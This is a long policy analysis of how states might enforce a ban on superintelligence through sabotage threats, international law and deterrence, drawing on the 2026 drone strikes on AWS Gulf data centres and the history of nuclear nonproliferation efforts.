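The advice against fortification draws on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences because each feared that a protected enemy might risk a first strike. Hendrycks and colleagues argue similarly that a government that buries a data centre looks as if it is preparing to build superintelligence and survive the response, and that even a rumour of such a plan could provoke an early attack. They therefore suggest formal understandings that nobody will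 build such fortifications.

They also want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would help those states leave ordinary AI services alone. Inspectors might eventually be AI systems that examine a project's code and report only whether it is dangerous, without revealing its secrets. Another suggestion is a joint off-switch that would let several states shut a project down together. By this stage MAIM would look much like a treaty. However, it is not meant to last for decades, only until states can develop more capable AI on terms that their rivals accept.

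An unprotected data centre is exposed to every enemy, including those with no interest in superintelligence. Amazon found this out in 2026.

### The attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third strike, in Bahrain, damaged another facility without hitting it directly. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* cites the Uptime Institute's view that this was the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, a company that rents out computing on the largest scale. Iran was retaliating for an American and Israeli military campaign, and nothing in the reports suggests that it wanted to stop AI research.

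Drone strikes on Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from firefighting did further harm. AWS warned within days that recovery would be slow, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The sites had guards, fences and cameras, but these don't protect against drones.

At first the disruption was local and limited, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Amazon groups its data centres into zones that are physically separate but within 100 kilometres of one another, so that other sites can take over when one fails. Mike Chapple, an IT specialist at the University of Notre Dame, told AP that losing one data centre would matter little, but losing several in a zone could leave too little capacity to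 handle the workload.

AWS's Bahrain region then lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September AWS gave up on recovering any data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three Emirati zones, as Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) described the struck data centres as still offline in September.

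Hendrycks and colleagues had argued that nobody can defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, but drones were enough to damage Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. The long recovery there is weaker evidence of how much time an attack on an AI project would gain, because Amazon could send customers to other countries and had little reason to hurry repairs in a war zone. A government racing to build superintelligence would repair its data centre as fast as it could.

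The customers who kept copies of their data elsewhere carried on, while the rest lost it for good. The same would be true of an AI developer.

### What would survive a strike

The most valuable product of a training run is the model's weights, which are easy to copy. At two bytes each, 500 billion weights take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers save copies during training so that a fault does not force them to start again. If they keep copies at another site, bombing the data centre destroys the chips but erases only the training done since the last off-site copy.

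Most of the staff would also survive a strike, with their knowledge intact, unless the attacker aimed to kill them. The draft's examples of Protective Actions concern hardware and facilities, not people. A strike therefore delays a project mainly by destroying chips, and the length of the delay depends on how many others the project has or can get.

Suppose a project is halfway through a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP on 100,000 H100-equivalents when an attack destroys them all. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, the second half would have taken another 58 days. If the project has a saved copy and 10,000 chips elsewhere, it needs about 19 months instead, so the attack delays it by about 17 months. If it has a second site as large as the first, the attack causes almost no delay.

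The project could also buy new chips. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.1 billion, which a rich government could afford, but a strict embargo might prevent the project from buying them at all. Force would therefore achieve most against a country that Washington could also cut off from the chip supply, and less against China, which has many data centres and makes its own chips.

An attacker might gain more time by destroying a chip factory, since these factories are few and hard to replace. But the factory might also supply makers of phones, cars and medical equipment, many of them in countries that support the ban.

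An attack would do little to stop developers from using a model once its training run has finished, because they can then copy it to other places and use it on far fewer chips than they needed to train it. This is another reason for the draft to allow action against preparations, although the evidence is weakest in those cases.

### Could a project hide underground?

A government that expected an attack might bury its data centre, as Iran buried its enrichment plant at Fordow. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this would rarely be worthwhile. They estimate that a buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a standard one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Engineers would have to remove enormous amounts of heat from below ground, and expanding the site tenfold later would be extremely difficult. The project would also still be vulnerable to hackers,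 disloyal staff and sabotage during construction.

These are the paper's own estimates for the world's largest supercomputer. A small site is much easier to bury, and an existing bunker or mine might be able to hold a thousand H100s.

Better algorithms would make small sites more useful. Hendrycks and colleagues give a ratio that implies a buried data centre takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, so if an ordinary one took eighteen months, a buried one would take between four and a half and seven and a half years. If the compute needed to train a given model kept falling threefold a year, it would fall about 140-fold in four and a half years, and a job that takes 140,000 chips today would take 1,000. A patient government might do better to dig a small bunker and wait. Going underground is therefore a poor option in a two-year race but a better one under a ban meant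 to last for decades, unless the ban also slows research.

### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that a threat to use force is illegal if using that force would be illegal. A state that publicly warns it will bomb data centres could therefore break international law even if it never attacks.

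The Charter contains two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force under Chapter VII, and Article 51 preserves each state's "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues' draft relies on Article 51, along with "longstanding precedent", and adds that the scale and speed of the danger may require pre-emptive action.

The best-known precedent is the *Caroline*, an American steamer that carried supplies to rebels in Canada. In December 1837 a British force crossed the Niagara River into the United States, set the ship on fire and sent it towards the falls. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later replied that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Its response also had to be limited to that need.

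An attack on a half-built data centre would fail Webster's test, because other governments would still have months to negotiate. An attack late in a dangerous training run might pass. Lawyers disagree, however, about whether the test still applies under the UN Charter.

Ian Brownlie argued in 1963 that Article 51 should be read literally, so a state must wait for an armed attack before using force in self-defense. Yoram Dinstein would also let a state intercept an attack that the enemy has irrevocably set in motion, but not act any earlier. Derek Bowett, by contrast, argued in 1958 that the word "inherent" in the article preserved the older right to act against an imminent attack. A panel of senior figures appointed by the UN secretary-general agreed in 2004 that states may respond to imminent attacks, but said that a state worried about a more distant danger must take its evidence to the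 Security Council.

Some lawyers would go further. Abraham Sofaer, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, argued in 2003 that a strict test of imminence makes little sense when the danger is very great. He would also weigh the size of the threat, its likelihood and the alternatives to force. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed that governments also consider whether they would get another chance to act. He was writing about terrorist groups, but his point applies well to superintelligence because the case for a ban assumes that it will be too late to act once the system exists.

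Even these broader theories assume that somebody is going to attack. If a developer loses control of its system, it may cause a catastrophe that no state ordered. A government has no accepted right to bomb a neighbour's nuclear reactor on the grounds that it is badly run. If the developer keeps control, it gains the ability to attack, but the law does not treat that ability as an attack. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that no rule limits a state's armaments unless the state has accepted one, and a country that never joined the ban would not have accepted its limits.

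Scher and colleagues could answer that the people who wrote the Charter in 1945 never considered an accident that might kill everyone, and that no government will let its people die to obey it. They may well be right about what governments would do, but the draft's claim overstates existing law. The draft also describes many actions as pre-emptive when they would be preventive, and preventive force has much less legal support. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor in Iraq in 1981.

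The United States has a practical reason to be careful about arguing that fear of another country's AI justifies an attack in self-defence. American companies own many of the largest AI data centres, and China could use the same argument to justify attacking those in Texas.

### Consent, sabotage and civilian targets

The draft has a stronger legal case for acting against its own members, because they would have agreed to Protective Actions in advance. One precedent for such consent is discouraging. Under a 1960 treaty, Britain, Greece and Turkey each reserved the right to take action to restore the constitutional order in Cyprus. Turkey invoked that right when it invaded in 1974 after a coup backed by the Greek junta, and its troops remain in the north of the island. Lawyers still dispute whether the treaty permitted force, because obligations under the UN Charter override those in other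 treaties. The draft bans permanent occupation to prevent this kind of abuse, but it gives the council no army to remove an occupier.

Cyber sabotage raises fewer legal problems if it does little damage. The Tallinn Manual, an academic guide to the law on cyber operations, would treat a hack as a use of force if its scale and effects matched those of a physical attack. Below that level, a state can often justify an otherwise illegal act as a countermeasure against a country that has broken an obligation to it. This would help members of the agreement act against a member that violated it, but a country outside the agreement would not have broken any promise to them.

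Attackers would also have to obey the laws of war, which allow them to target only objects that contribute to military action. An army's data centre might qualify, but a private company's might not, even if it were training a very dangerous AI, particularly if it also stored hospital records or ran a bank's payments. The law requires attackers to take all feasible precautions for civilians and to call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive, which is a stricter standard than the draft's phrase "subject to mission requirements".

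### The Security Council's power and the veto

The Security Council could avoid most of the difficulties with self-defence. Under Chapter VII it can act against any "threat to the peace", so nobody has to show that an armed attack is coming. In Resolution 1540 (2004), it declared the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to be such a threat and required every state to keep them from terrorists. It could make a similar finding about superintelligence and authorise force against projects that broke the ban.

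A UN Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or Britain. If the United States and China agreed on one, they would still have to persuade the other three not to block it. They might succeed if the target were an isolated country that none of the five protected.

The Security Council's slowness would be another obstacle. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the council condemned the invasion the same day but took almost four months to authorise force. A project with 100,000 chips could complete nine training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. The council could shorten the delay by adopting a resolution in advance that set the limits and authorised members to act as soon as someone broke them.

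Such a resolution would give the draft's Protective Actions a much better legal basis than Article 51 does. But China and the United States would each have to accept that the resolution might one day authorise an attack on its own data centres. Each would probably insist on an exemption or on a further vote that it could veto.

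## What would make the threat credible

The United States could set limits, detect a breach and prepare an attack, and still fail to deter a government that wants superintelligence. That government also has to believe that the United States would carry out its threat, and would leave it alone if it complied. A simple model shows how much deterrence depends on each belief.

### The builder's calculation

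Suppose a government expects a net gain *G* from building superintelligence. Other states have a chance *d* of stopping it. If they succeed, it also suffers a penalty *L*, on top of losing the project. Its average result is (1 − *d*)*G* − *dL*, so the project stops being worthwhile when

*d* ≥ *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

The table uses invented numbers, with *G* set at 100. The last column covers an attack that only delays the project, so the builder still eventually gets half its gain.

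| Added penalty (*L*) | Chance of being stopped needed to deter | Needed if the builder still keeps half its gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | No chance is high enough |
| 100 | 50% | 67% |
| 400 | 20% | 22% |

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American think tank, have made an objection to MAIM that corresponds to the first row. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that halting a project has "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack". A government that gives up its project is certain to lose it, so it may as well carry on and lose it only if the saboteurs succeed. This slightly overstates the case, because a government whose project is sabotaged has also wasted its money. But if that loss is worth 10, the chance of successful sabotage needed to deter the government falls only from 100 to 91 per cent.

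MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) explains the weakness using the standard distinction between deterrence by denial, which threatens to make an action fail, and deterrence by punishment, which threatens a penalty beyond the action itself. Sabotage is a form of denial, so it deters only if failure is close to certain. MIRI doubts that sabotage would be that reliable, because developers can return to an earlier copy of a model and an attacker would struggle to disable chips spread across many sites and owners. In two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese sides have commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both have continued at a slower pace. A few games are weak evidence, but their results fit the last column of the table better than the middle one.

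To add a penalty, an enforcer would have to threaten things unrelated to AI, the top rung of MAIM's escalation ladder. MIRI thinks such a threat would be strong enough to deter but much more likely to lead to uncontrolled escalation.

### What sabotage could still achieve

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can be useful even against a rival that refuses to stop. The rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. If other states threatened only projects that used the most dangerous methods, such as intelligence recursion, the rival would also have a reason to choose safer ones.

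The argument about safer methods is the stronger of the two. Suppose recursion is worth 100 to a government, a slower method that nobody threatens is worth 60, and sabotage brings no added penalty. The government does better with the slower method once the chance of sabotage passes 40 per cent, but only certain sabotage of every method would make it give up superintelligence altogether. Threatening sabotage may therefore be quite effective at changing how a government pursues superintelligence, but a ban has to prevent the slower method too.

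Protection reduces the builder's gain, but it also makes the project harder to stop, which is why the builder pays for it. If protection costs 30, *G* falls from 100 to 70, and with a penalty of 100 the chance of stopping the project needed to deter the builder drops from 50 to 41 per cent. But if protection also cut the actual chance from 50 to 30 per cent, the builder would go ahead.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a rival that hardened its project and refused to negotiate would reveal its intentions, and that other states could then justifiably consider "sober next steps". They do not believe any state would bid for dominance if it expected that response. They may be right, but the deterrent would then be those next steps, which are a penalty in the sense of *L*, so their reply works best if MAIM includes more than sabotage.

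Deterrence also becomes harder as AI gets cheaper. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) sets out a RAND framework in which each actor weighs the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it, so more actors have a reason to want it as costs fall. A government that values a capability at 30 has no reason to build it for 50, so nobody needs to deter it. If the cost falls threefold in a year, the government stands to gain about 13, and an enforcer threatening a penalty of 100 needs a 12 per cent chance of stopping the project to deter it. If the cost falls threefold again the next year, the enforcer needs a 20 per cent chance, and other governments that had found the project too expensive become interested.

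### What the builder believes about the danger

So far *G* has been fixed, but it depends on how dangerous the builder thinks superintelligence is. Let *q* be its estimate of the chance of disaster, *V* the value of success and *D* the harm from disaster. Then

*G* = (1 − *q*)*V* − *qD*

Suppose a government values success at 100 (*V*) and would lose 1,000 in a disaster (*D*). If it puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent, it expects a gain of 45 from building superintelligence. With a penalty of 100 for being stopped, others would need a 31 per cent chance of stopping it to deter it, compared with 50 per cent if it saw no danger. If it puts the chance of disaster at 8 per cent, the expected gain falls to 12 and the required chance of stopping it to 11 per cent. Above about 9 per cent, the expected gain is negative and no threat is necessary.

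Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this effect. In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, they argue that a government which understood the danger would have no incentive to break a ban, because its leaders do not want to die either. They note that North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons against its enemies. They concede, as the model also implies, that a reckless state might go ahead if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone.

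Their argument holds for leaders who share their near-certainty of disaster. It is much weaker for leaders who listen to a wider range of experts. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, roughly half or more put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction below 10 per cent, so a president could find respectable advisers on either side of the 9 per cent threshold. The threshold also depends on the leader's values. A leader who thinks disaster is only three times as bad as success is good would build at any risk below 25 per cent.

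Fear of a rival weakens the argument further. Suppose a government expects to lose 100 if a rival builds a superintelligence and controls it, and thinks the chance of disaster is the same whoever builds it. If it puts that chance at 20 per cent, it should hold back only if it thinks the rival is less than 43 per cent likely to build one instead. That threshold rises to 82 per cent if it puts the chance of disaster at 50 per cent, and to near certainty if it puts it at 95 per cent. A government that thinks disaster more likely should therefore accept a greater risk that its rival will build, but only people as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares would hold back almost regardless of what others did.

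Real governments do not calculate this precisely. MIRI points out that leaders are often risk-averse, so a high chance of losing a huge investment might deter them even when the average result is favourable. It adds that the same uncertainty could instead make them assume the worst about a rival and gamble.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a leader who remained unconvinced that superintelligence is dangerous would probably not defy major powers that saw any project to build it as a threat to their own survival. The threat's credibility therefore depends on whether the enforcers, rather than the builder, fear superintelligence enough to act.

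### Whether the enforcer would act

An enforcer's threat is credible if the enforcer expects less harm from carrying it out, including any retaliation, than from letting the project continue. Suppose an uncontrolled superintelligence and a nuclear war would each do the enforcer 1,000 units of harm. All figures here are invented.

| | Open attack on a non-nuclear state | Open attack on a nuclear state | Covert sabotage of a nuclear state |
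|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the attack itself | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Expected cost of retaliation | 10 | 100 (a 10% chance of nuclear war) | 10 (a 1% chance) |
| Share of the danger removed | Half | Half | A tenth |
| Danger needed to justify acting | 4% | 22% | 15% |

The last row is the chance that the project would end in disaster if left alone. A government that thinks the project has a 20 per cent chance of producing superintelligence, and that superintelligence has a 50 per cent chance of escaping control, would put the danger at 10 per cent. At that level, it could credibly threaten a non-nuclear state but not a nuclear one. Doubt about the evidence lowers the estimate, so a government only half sure that it has found the right building must halve it.

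Covert sabotage is more credible than an airstrike against a nuclear state because it is less likely to start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little excuse to spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology, since they already do so routinely. But the operations a government is most willing to carry out also do the least harm to the builder.

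An enforcer probably could not destroy enough of the other side's nuclear weapons in a first strike to prevent retaliation. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney examines even speculative methods, such as miniature drones that block missile launchers, and expects them to leave potentially dozens of warheads ready to fire.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, raises a more basic doubt about the threat, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This seriously weakens a threat to end a rival's whole AI industry. Attacking one very large training site would take far fewer weapons, so the threat's credibility depends heavily on how concentrated a rogue project is. Mazarr also thinks a rival might finish its project before anyone attacked and then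 be able to prevent the attack. A government that expected to do this would have little to fear.

### Making a threat believable

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished threats that need no explanation from threats that a country might prefer not to carry out when the time came. When Churchill promised that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed that he was still weighing whether to fight. The decision to go to war over Germany's attack on Poland, by contrast, was a matter of policy. In a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff* (2026), Schelling wrote that no one doubted American troops would defend California, though he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France.

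A state can make the harder kind of threat more believable by making it difficult for itself to back down. Commanders have burned their own ships after landing to show everyone that they could not retreat. Governments issue public warnings that would be humiliating to abandon, or move forces at great expense. To enforce a ban, Congress could pass a law that automatically imposes sanctions when inspectors report a breach. An automatic military response would be even more frightening, but very dangerous because most alarms may be false.

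Yudkowsky and Soares want the threat against a rogue project to be as credible as a threat to defend California. If American leaders really believe that a data centre in another country could kill their own families, they hardly need to prove that they would act. Foreign governments will judge that belief partly by what Washington allows AI companies to do in California, where several of the leading ones are based.

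### The assurance dilemma

A threat can fail even if everyone believes it. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) reports that American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time, depending on how scholars count. These figures may somewhat understate how often threats work, because they leave out states that give in before anyone threatens them. But Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, thinks scholars and officials have concentrated too much on making threats frightening. A threat works only if the target can avoid the punishment by complying. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, likewise warns that an unconditional threat may push a state into the action it was meant to prevent.

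Pauly's assurance dilemma is that steps that make a threat more credible often make it harder to believe the promise not to carry it out if the other side complies. A state that masses bombers near a border looks more willing to attack, but also more likely to attack whatever the other side does.

The model can include this. Let *a* be the chance that the builder suffers the penalty even if it complies. The threat then works only when

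*d* ≥ (*G* + *aL*) ÷ (*G* + *L*)

With a gain of 100, a penalty of 100 and complete trust, an enforcer needs a 50 per cent chance of stopping the project. Raising the penalty to 400 cuts that to 20 per cent if the builder still trusts the enforcer. But if the heavier threat convinces the builder that it has a 50 per cent chance of being punished even if it complies, the enforcer needs 60 per cent, more than it needed with the smaller penalty. A penalty of any size deters only if punishment is more likely for those who build than for those who comply.

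Pauly gives the example of the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941. When Japan offered concessions at the end of August, President Roosevelt responded with two further conditions, and in late November he made ten more demands. Pauly argues that Japanese leaders concluded the embargo would continue whatever they did, and chose war. He accepts that no theory of coercion fully explains that decision, since Japan's government was militaristic and already at war in China.

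The Cuban missile crisis ended better. Kennedy pledged not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, though Americans have often remembered the crisis as a test of nerve. Pauly cites research in Russian archives by Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, which found that Khrushchev was preparing to accept the pledge before he knew of the offer on Turkey. If so, that assurance did more to end the crisis than the bargain over Turkey.

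### Why a target might expect punishment anyway

Pauly identifies several reasons why a state may doubt that compliance will protect it, and each would affect a ban on superintelligence.

Tying one punishment to several demands weakens a threat, because conceding on one of them brings no relief. The United States objects to China's trade practices, cyber espionage, human rights record and military pressure on Taiwan. If China gave up superintelligence and Washington kept the same chip controls for other reasons, China would have gained nothing. Pauly proposes attaching a separate punishment to each demand. Washington would have to say which restrictions it would lift if China complied with the ban, and could no longer use them in other disputes.

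Giving more states the power to attack makes the threat more believable, but it weakens the promise that a country will be spared if it complies. The MIRI draft makes this problem worse by letting any member take Protective Actions without waiting for the Executive Council. A suspected state might convince Washington that its data centre was harmless and still fear a strike by a more nervous neighbour. Requiring the council's approval for any attack would solve that problem, but it would also let the United States or China veto the response to a real breach.

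A state may fear that coming clean will give others new reasons to punish it, or better means of doing so. To complete the register that the MIRI draft requires, a government that had smuggled some of its chips would have to admit it, and any government would be giving potential attackers a list of targets. Pauly recommends that coercers share what they already know, so that the coerced state loses little by admitting it. Intelligence agencies dislike sharing what they know because it can expose their sources.

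Some threats inherently assure the target that it won't be punished if it complies. Pauly argues that the ideal threat loses its force when the target complies. A threat to bomb an illegal training cluster comes close, because once the owner has dismantled the cluster there is nothing left to bomb. Sanctions give less assurance, since they are usually already in force during negotiations and someone must act to lift them. Narrow threats against AI hardware are therefore the most trustworthy kind, but they are also close to the first row of the builder's table, where the penalty is too small to deter.

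### Could Washington forbid what American companies are building?

A threat can be credible even if the country making it is hypocritical. The United States has thousands of nuclear weapons and still used force in 2025 to stop Iran from getting any. A weak state might obey an American ban on superintelligence for the same reason it obeys other American demands, even if companies in San Francisco kept trying to build it.

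American development would undermine the threat against a strong state in three ways. First, it would increase the gain from defying the ban. Suppose China expected to gain 100 from building superintelligence and to lose 200 if only the United States built it. Building would then be worth 300 more to China than holding back. If being stopped carried a penalty of 400, deterring China would require a 43 per cent chance of stopping it, compared with 20 per cent if the United States also held back. Delaney estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that China would come to expect American superintelligence to disempower it.

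American development would also reduce the benefit of an attack. If an American company were a few months from superintelligence, destroying a Chinese project would do little to protect anyone from loss of control. The only clear gain would be American dominance, and China would see the attack as an attempt to secure it. Finally, a president who called superintelligence a threat to human survival while allowing Americans to build it would show that he did not mean it.

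Washington would have to restrain its own companies and agencies before a threat against China could work as part of a ban. At a minimum, it would need a law that set the same limits for Americans as for foreigners. The law would have to cover American companies abroad, since they could, as Leahy and Alfour warn, move their projects to countries such as the United Arab Emirates. Foreign governments would also need to be able to verify American compliance, which Leahy and Alfour argue would give adversaries less reason to escalate out of fear of a secret American project.

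The order of these steps matters, because a complete halt without China could use up an American lead of about six months. Congress could pass the law in advance, to take effect when China adopted a matching one. That would carry little risk, but it would be weak evidence of American intent, since a government that never expected China to agree could do the same. Opening the largest American data centres to Chinese inspectors would be a more convincing first step, because it would hurt a government planning secret training runs more than an honest one, which would have little to lose beyond commercial and military secrets. Washington could also suspend its largest runs for two months and extend the suspension only if China suspended its own. Even if China advanced at full speed during those two months, that would risk about a third of the lead.

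Some critics of MAIM want Washington to rely less on threats and more on promises. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress, though he accepts that there is too little trust for promises to be enough. A general pledge like this would rule out enforcing a ban by force, but a ban does need a narrower pledge never to attack a project that stays within agreed limits.

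Mazarr also wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden parts of its AI infrastructure so that a first strike could not disable them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly favours resilience over measures that would disrupt American progress. This approach makes sense if AI advances gradually and no country gains a decisive lead, which is what Mazarr expects. Under a ban it would be self-defeating, because a government that planned to cheat would also build hidden and fortified data centres.

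### Could the promise outlast one presidency?

A ban might have to last for decades, but an American president serves for four or eight years, so China would have to trust the successors of whoever signed the agreement. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of his book, Pauly suggests that democracies may find it especially hard to give credible assurances because power passes between parties that want different things. He cites the Trump administration's 2018 decision to reimpose the sanctions on Iran that the United States had waived under the 2015 nuclear deal.

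A treaty approved by two-thirds of the Senate would be a stronger commitment than an executive agreement, but not a permanent one. George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a Senate vote. A law limiting American AI companies would be harder to undo because only Congress could repeal it, though a new president could enforce it less strictly.

Congress can also make American promises less reliable. A 2017 law restricted the president's power to lift sanctions imposed on Russia for interfering in the 2016 election. Before waiving the penalties for cyberattacks, the president had to provide evidence that Russia had tried to reduce such attacks, and Congress then had at least 30 days to vote on the change. Congress wanted to stop the president from being too lenient, but the law also gave Russia reason to think the sanctions would stay whatever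 it did. Pauly recommends that sanctions laws let the president waive penalties or make them expire on a set date so that nobody has to vote to reward an adversary. A ban would therefore need laws that make American sanctions easy to lift and American restraint hard to reverse, although Congress usually prefers the opposite.

Physical limits would be more dependable than legal ones. If the United States still had 100,000 idle H100s in one place, a new president could abandon the ban and complete a large training run within two weeks. If it had destroyed most of its chips, or placed them in facilities where foreign inspectors could see any attempt to use them, a change of policy would take months or years to become dangerous. China would then have time to respond, and would not have to trust future presidents to keep the ban.

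## What attempts to stop nuclear weapons programmes achieved

Governments have tried for eighty years to stop one another from building nuclear weapons, using treaties, sanctions, sabotage and bombs. These efforts are the closest thing to a test of how governments might enforce a ban on superintelligence. The record is more mixed than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, where they write that "This method has worked before." Pressure stopped South Korea and Taiwan and slowed Iraq and Iran, but it made no visible difference to the Soviet Union or China.

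### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. On 14 June its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onwards. Countries that broke the rules would face swift and certain punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it.

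Baruch based the plan on an American report written under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, but he added the punishment himself. Acheson thought the addition would contribute nothing to a treaty and would almost certainly stop the Soviet Union from accepting one.

The Soviet Union had several reasons to refuse. The United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working, and even after giving them up it would still know how to make them. Foreign inspectors would enter a closed country. Washington's friends had a majority at the United Nations, so without a veto Moscow could expect to lose any vote on punishment. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that the United States destroy its bombs first and that governments settle the controls afterwards, but neither side would go first. The Americans also tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks.

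On 30 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. Stalin's scientists had been working on a bomb since the war, with help from spies, and they tested one in August 1949. There is no sign that the plan delayed them.

Baruch's threat of punishment was also not credible, because punishing the Soviet Union would have meant a world war. MIRI's earlier draft followed Baruch in ruling out a veto, but its later one gives Washington and Beijing the kind of veto Stalin would have insisted on.

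### American plans to attack China's programme

According to one of his advisers, President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) used declassified documents to reconstruct what Kennedy's government considered doing about it.

In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to force China to accept a test ban treaty, including sabotage by Chinese Nationalists from Taiwan, a naval blockade, air raids on nuclear sites and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. But General Curtis LeMay, the Chiefs' acting chairman, called overt force unrealistic. The United States would risk retaliation and escalation if it acted alone, and China might sign the treaty and then break it. He thought Soviet cooperation could make the difference between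 a wider war and a quick Chinese surrender on the issue.

American officials proposed joint action against China's nuclear programme to Moscow at least three times in 1963 and 1964, without success. Khrushchev told Kennedy's envoy that China would become more restrained once it had nuclear weapons, since the countries that lacked them shouted the loudest. He could hardly side with Washington against another communist state, even though he was quarrelling with it.

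In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, completed a study of possible attacks on China's nuclear programme. He estimated that an attack would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years. China would then probably rebuild underground, behind stronger air defences, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Johnson also expected China to be cautious once it had the bomb, so he did not think the delay was worth the risk. On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' recommendation to let China test a bomb rather than attack without provocation. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October.

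American analysts assumed that China would use plutonium in its bomb, and mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. The bomb China tested used enriched uranium, probably from a plant at Lanzhou. Robert Johnson's study had described that plant as incomplete and perhaps impossible to complete, although it had produced its first satisfactory weapons material in January 1964. Some officials had proposed sending commandos to destroy Baotou, which would have left Lanzhou intact. The day before the test, CIA scientists predicted that it would take place within six to eight months, though they conceded that it could happen at any time.

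President Johnson could let China build the bomb because the United States could tolerate a nuclear-armed China, but a president who thought a Chinese superintelligence would kill everyone could not make the same choice. Others would probably cite Kennedy's fears as a reason for calm, though, since the disaster he expected from the Chinese bomb never came.

### South Korea and Taiwan

Pressure on American allies worked much better. President Park Chung-hee of South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from his country. He arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. The United States threatened to withhold loans for a South Korean power reactor and warned that the security relationship was also at risk. Park cancelled the French purchase in January 1976.

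Taiwan began its programme after China's nuclear test and obtained a Canadian research reactor that could produce plutonium. Under American pressure, it promised in 1976 to stop work on extracting plutonium, but some of the work continued. In January 1988 Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear institute and a CIA informant, fled to the United States with evidence of the programme. Taiwan then shut down the reactor at American insistence. Neither South Korea nor Taiwan has built a bomb.

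Both governments relied on the United States for protection against a neighbour that wanted to conquer them, and for much of their trade and nuclear fuel. They stood to lose these things if they continued their weapons programmes, and had good reason to believe they would keep them if they complied. In the deterrence model, the added penalty for continuing was large, and the risk of suffering it despite complying was small.

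The pressure took sustained effort, however. Taiwan gave in fully only after a second confrontation, twelve years after it first promised to stop, and American officials might have missed the later work without a well-placed informant. Washington also had to keep defending both places. A guarantee of protection is a weaker substitute for superintelligence if a government wants the technology for economic growth or thinks it will soon make every existing army obsolete.

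### Why sanctions work best before a programme begins

In 1976 and 1977 Congress passed laws that cut off American aid to countries trading in the most sensitive nuclear technology. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Nicholas Miller, 2014) compared countries around the world between 1950 and 2000 and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. It found that sanctions since the late 1970s had failed to halt weapons programmes already under way but had deterred other states from starting them.

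His explanation is that leaders consider in advance what they could lose. Those whose countries depend heavily on American trade and protection decide against a weapons programme, so Washington never has to punish them. The governments that go ahead are mostly isolated and have little to lose, so Washington imposes sanctions on the countries least likely to change course in response.

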